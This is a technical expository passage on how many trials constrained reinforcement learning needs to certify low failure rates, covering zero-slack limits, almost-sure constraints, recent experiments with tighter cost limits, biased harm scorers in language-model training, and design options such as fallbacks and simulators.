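Showing that a given policy is safe takes far fewer trials than finding the best safe policy. If a policy fails with probability p in each trial, the probability that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so that many failure-free trials show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. For example, showing that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 failure-free trials.

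A safe policy may not pass this test. If its true failure rate is p/2, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, and at p/10 the chance is 74%. A longer test can allow some failures. With 200,000 trials and up to 12 failures allowed, a policy that fails at rate p passes about 4% of the time, and one that fails at rate p/2 passes about 79%.

The opposite task is to detect actions that fail too often. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, give a test that updates a likelihood ratio after every trial. The designer chooses a margin m and a probability α of wrongly rejecting an action whose failure rate is p − m or less. The test then rejects any action whose rate is above p after an average of at most

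1 + log(1/α)/kl(p, p − m)

trials, where kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two failure rates. With p = 10⁻⁴ and α = 0.05, this is 155,000 trials for m = p/2 and 5.6 million for m = p/10. For small m the divergence is about m²/(2p), so the number of trials again grows as p/m². The test gives no guarantee for actions with failure rates between p − m and p.

### When there is no slack

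If the slack is exactly zero, no algorithm with a finite expected number of samples can meet the strict standard on every problem. A two-action example shows why. Each trial gives a constraint reward of 0 or 1, and the required average is 1/2. The learner knows that the safe action earns no reward and has an average constraint reward of exactly 1/2. The fast action earns a reward of 1, and its average constraint reward is either 1/2 or 1/2 − e.

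If the fast action averages 1/2, the best policy always plays it, but if it averages 1/2 - e for any e > 0, playing it at all breaks the constraint. The slack is zero in both cases because no policy can average more than 1/2. Telling the two cases apart takes about 13,000 trials for e = 0.01 and 1.3 million for e = 0.001. The learner doesn't know how small e might be, so when the fast action does average 1/2, no finite expected number of trials is enough. Tightening the limit doesn't help, because no policy satisfies a stricter one.

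A rule such as "never enter an unsafe state" also has zero slack, because as an expectation constraint it requires the expected number of failures to be at most zero, and no policy can have fewer than zero. Such a rule can still be easy to learn, because a single failure proves that an action is unsafe. Castellano and colleagues show that a learner that drops each action after its first failure never drops a safe one. The learner needs an average of 1/μ trials to catch an action that fails with probability μ. When μ = 0.001, it has a 95% chance of catching the action within about 3,000 trials, whereas detecting a difference of 0.001 between probabilities near one half takes 1.3 million.

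The learner still has to fail once with each unsafe action to discover that it is unsafe, so a real system may need to do this part of its learning in a simulator.

A clean record also can't prove that the probability of failure is exactly zero, because it might just be very small. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, therefore assume that every transition is either impossible or has probability at least μ. With a simulator, the learner then finds every possible transition with probability at least 1 − δ if it draws

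(1/μ)·log(2S²A/δ)

samples of each state-action pair. For 100 states, 10 actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,500 samples per pair, or 1.5 million in total. The unconstrained benchmark for the same numbers of states and actions, with H = 10 and ε = 0.1, was 100 million.

Neither the horizon nor the reward error appears in this formula, because the learner only needs to know which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. Finding the safe policy with the highest reward takes more samples. The guarantee also depends on the assumed value of μ being correct. If the designer assumed μ = 0.01 but a dangerous transition has probability 10⁻⁶, the learner will probably miss it.

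Damage may appear only several steps after the action that made it inevitable. The learner therefore works backwards, treating an action as unsafe if it can cause damage immediately or lead to a state where every action is unsafe. In this case, the bound on the expected number of samples grows in proportion to one plus the longest such delay.

The same approach works for a rule that allows at most a fixed number of failures per episode. The learner computes the smallest remaining allowance that makes each action safe, assuming the worst possible transition always occurs. The agent must then track how many failures it has left.

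A limit on damage in every episode is a much stronger requirement than a limit on the average. In an example by Castellano and colleagues, moving left earns a reward of 1 and causes one unit of damage, while moving right ends the episode. An agent that may never exceed 5 units moves left five times and then right. An agent that must keep its average damage at 5 moves left with probability 5/6 each time, and exceeds 5 units in about a third of its episodes.

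### Experiments with tighter limits

*SGPC* (2026) tests seven methods for training neural-network policies on simulated robots, with cost limits of 25, 15 and 5 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. Two of the methods are new. During training, they search near the policy's chosen action for actions with lower predicted violations, and move the policy towards them. Of the four tasks tested at every limit, three use one million training steps and the fourth uses three million, regardless of the limit. Each reported cost is an average over 500 test episodes from five training runs.

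The table counts how often the average cost ended above the limit, with each method on each task as one case.

| Cost limit | Five earlier methods | Two new methods |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 of 20 | 0 of 8 |
| 15 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 8 |
| 5 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 8 |

The earlier methods exceed the limit more often as it tightens, but the new methods meet it with the same amount of data. So a shortage of data can't explain the earlier methods' violations on these tasks.

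The new methods' success doesn't contradict the lower bounds either. On a hopping task with a limit of 5, one of them had no cost in its test episodes, which suggests that the slack is nearly as large as the limit. Reducing the limit from 25 to 5 would then multiply the worst-case sample requirement by 25. The method needed no extra steps, and its reward fell only from 1,121 to 1,046. But nobody knows the best possible reward under either limit, so the experiment doesn't show how close the policies are to optimal. The task may also be much easier than the worst case with the same slack.

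Tighter limits reduced reward on some tasks. On a navigation task, the same method's reward fell from 25.6 to 18.7 when the limit dropped from 25 to 5.

*OmniPiano* (2026) varies a limit on actuator power for simulated robot hands that play the piano. It trains two standard algorithms, CPO and CUP, for five million steps with limits of 144, 43.2, 14.4 and 4.32, with three runs for each limit. Both algorithms still exceed the strictest limit at the end of training. CPO plays less accurately under the two strictest limits than under the two looser ones, whereas CUP plays least accurately under the loosest. These results could reflect too little data or a weakness that both algorithms share.

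Varying the amount of data at a fixed limit also gives mixed results. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends training to three million steps on two difficult tasks with a cost limit of 25. On one task, both of its algorithms improve substantially, although one still exceeds the limit, with an average cost of 30.3. On the other task, rewards stay close to zero.

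To measure how slack affects the amount of data an algorithm needs, an experiment would have to vary both the slack and the amount of data on problems whose best feasible reward is known. Such an experiment could not establish a lower bound, because an untested algorithm might need less data.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost limit to zero for every method it compares on its simulated navigation and speed-limit tasks, with the aim of making violations almost impossible. Costs can't be negative, so these problems have no slack and the strict sample bounds don't apply to them.

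Experiments on language models raise a different problem because they often measure the constraint with another model, which scores responses for harm and can be biased. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, finds that bias in an off-the-shelf scorer, rather than the chosen limit, determines how the multiplier behaves. The standard training method also rescales its scores in a way that cancels the multiplier's effect. Correcting the scorer with a few hundred labelled responses and fixing the rescaling reduced the rate of harmful responses on new prompts from 8.9% to 4.8%.

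The lower bounds assume that the learner observes the constraint without bias. If the scorer is biased, collecting more responses doesn't remove the bias. A few hundred labels are far too few to check a very small failure limit. Even if all 300 labelled responses in a sample were harmless, they would show only that the rate of harm is probably below 1%.

### What a designer can do

A designer who can't collect enough data under a tight limit can change the problem or find data that is easier to collect. The table applies the rare-failure calculation to the two-action example with p = 10⁻⁴ and gives trial numbers per action.

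| Choice | Change | Trials | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original problem | – | 4 million | – |
| Accept a tolerance | Failure rate may reach 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 250,000 | Up to 20% more failures |
| Add a safer fallback | Safe action's failure rate falls from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 million | Building and testing the fallback |
| Accept lower reward | ε rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | 440,000 | Reward may be 0.3 below the best |
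| Use a simulator | Most trials are simulated | 4 million | Errors in the simulator |

Accepting a tolerance of 2 × 10⁻⁵ means the slack no longer affects the number of trials, because this tolerance is above the crossover at εζ = 5 × 10⁻⁶. If 10⁻⁴ is a hard limit, giving the learner a limit of 8 × 10⁻⁵ reduces the number of trials by the same amount but lowers the best attainable reward from 0.5 to 0.3.

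*Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) points out that methods for identifying good actions quickly guarantee safety only to within a given tolerance, even when the learner is allowed to take unsafe actions while it explores.

A safer fallback might be an emergency stop or a handover to a human operator. In the example, adding one raises the best reward from 0.5 to 0.66 because it offsets more of the fast action's failures. An estimation error also reduces the reward by less, because the two actions' failure rates are further apart.

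The benefit is much larger when the original slack is tiny. If the fast action fails at a rate of 1.05p and the safe action at 0.95p, the learner needs about 400 million trials. A fallback that fails at 0.05p reduces this to about 4 million and raises the best reward to 0.95. However, the designer needs good evidence that the fallback is that safe. Showing that its failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 failure-free trials, unless an engineering argument can replace some of them.

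A feasibility test can show whether a fallback is necessary. Gangrade and colleagues suggest that practitioners should improve the set of available actions if the result is negative, and that a positive result would justify searching for the best policy.

**Accepting lower reward.** Tripling the permitted reward loss reduces the number of trials ninefold. In practice, a designer may give safety a large weight. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) compares two ways of weighting safety when training a language model. With a weight that adapted between 3 and 10, many responses to prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards remained unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, every response scored as safe under the cost model, but training also heavily penalised safe responses close to the boundary.

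A designer can sometimes find out how much a limit would reduce reward before choosing it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) enforces a cost limit without retraining the language model, by making responses more or less likely according to their reward minus λ times their cost. Once the reward and cost models are fixed, the limit affects the best policy only through λ, so comparing several limits only requires solving for λ at each one. A sharp rise in λ would indicate that tightening the limit further would greatly reduce reward.

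Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) report training up to 200 times as fast as with comparable simulators that run on ordinary processors, and they train each policy for 500 million steps. At 1,000 steps per episode, 4 million episodes would take the same number of steps as eight of those training runs, and the 40 billion episodes in the general bound would take the same number as 80,000 runs.

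A simulator can also start an episode in a dangerous situation. Suppose a robot reaches an icy slope in 1% of episodes and falls in 1% of those, so its overall failure rate is 10⁻⁴. Estimating that rate to within 5% from whole episodes takes about 4 million episodes. Estimating the two probabilities separately takes about 80,000 trials for each, because each is 100 times larger than the overall failure rate.

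More simulated data can't correct an inaccurate simulator. In the two-action example, the simulated failure rates would have to match the real ones to within about 5 × 10⁻⁶. This is especially hard for simulators learned from data, such as the world model that *SafeDojo* (2026) uses to train robot-control policies under a safety constraint. The final policy should still be tested in real trials. About 30,000 trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that its real failure rate is below 10⁻⁴, however inaccurate the simulator was.
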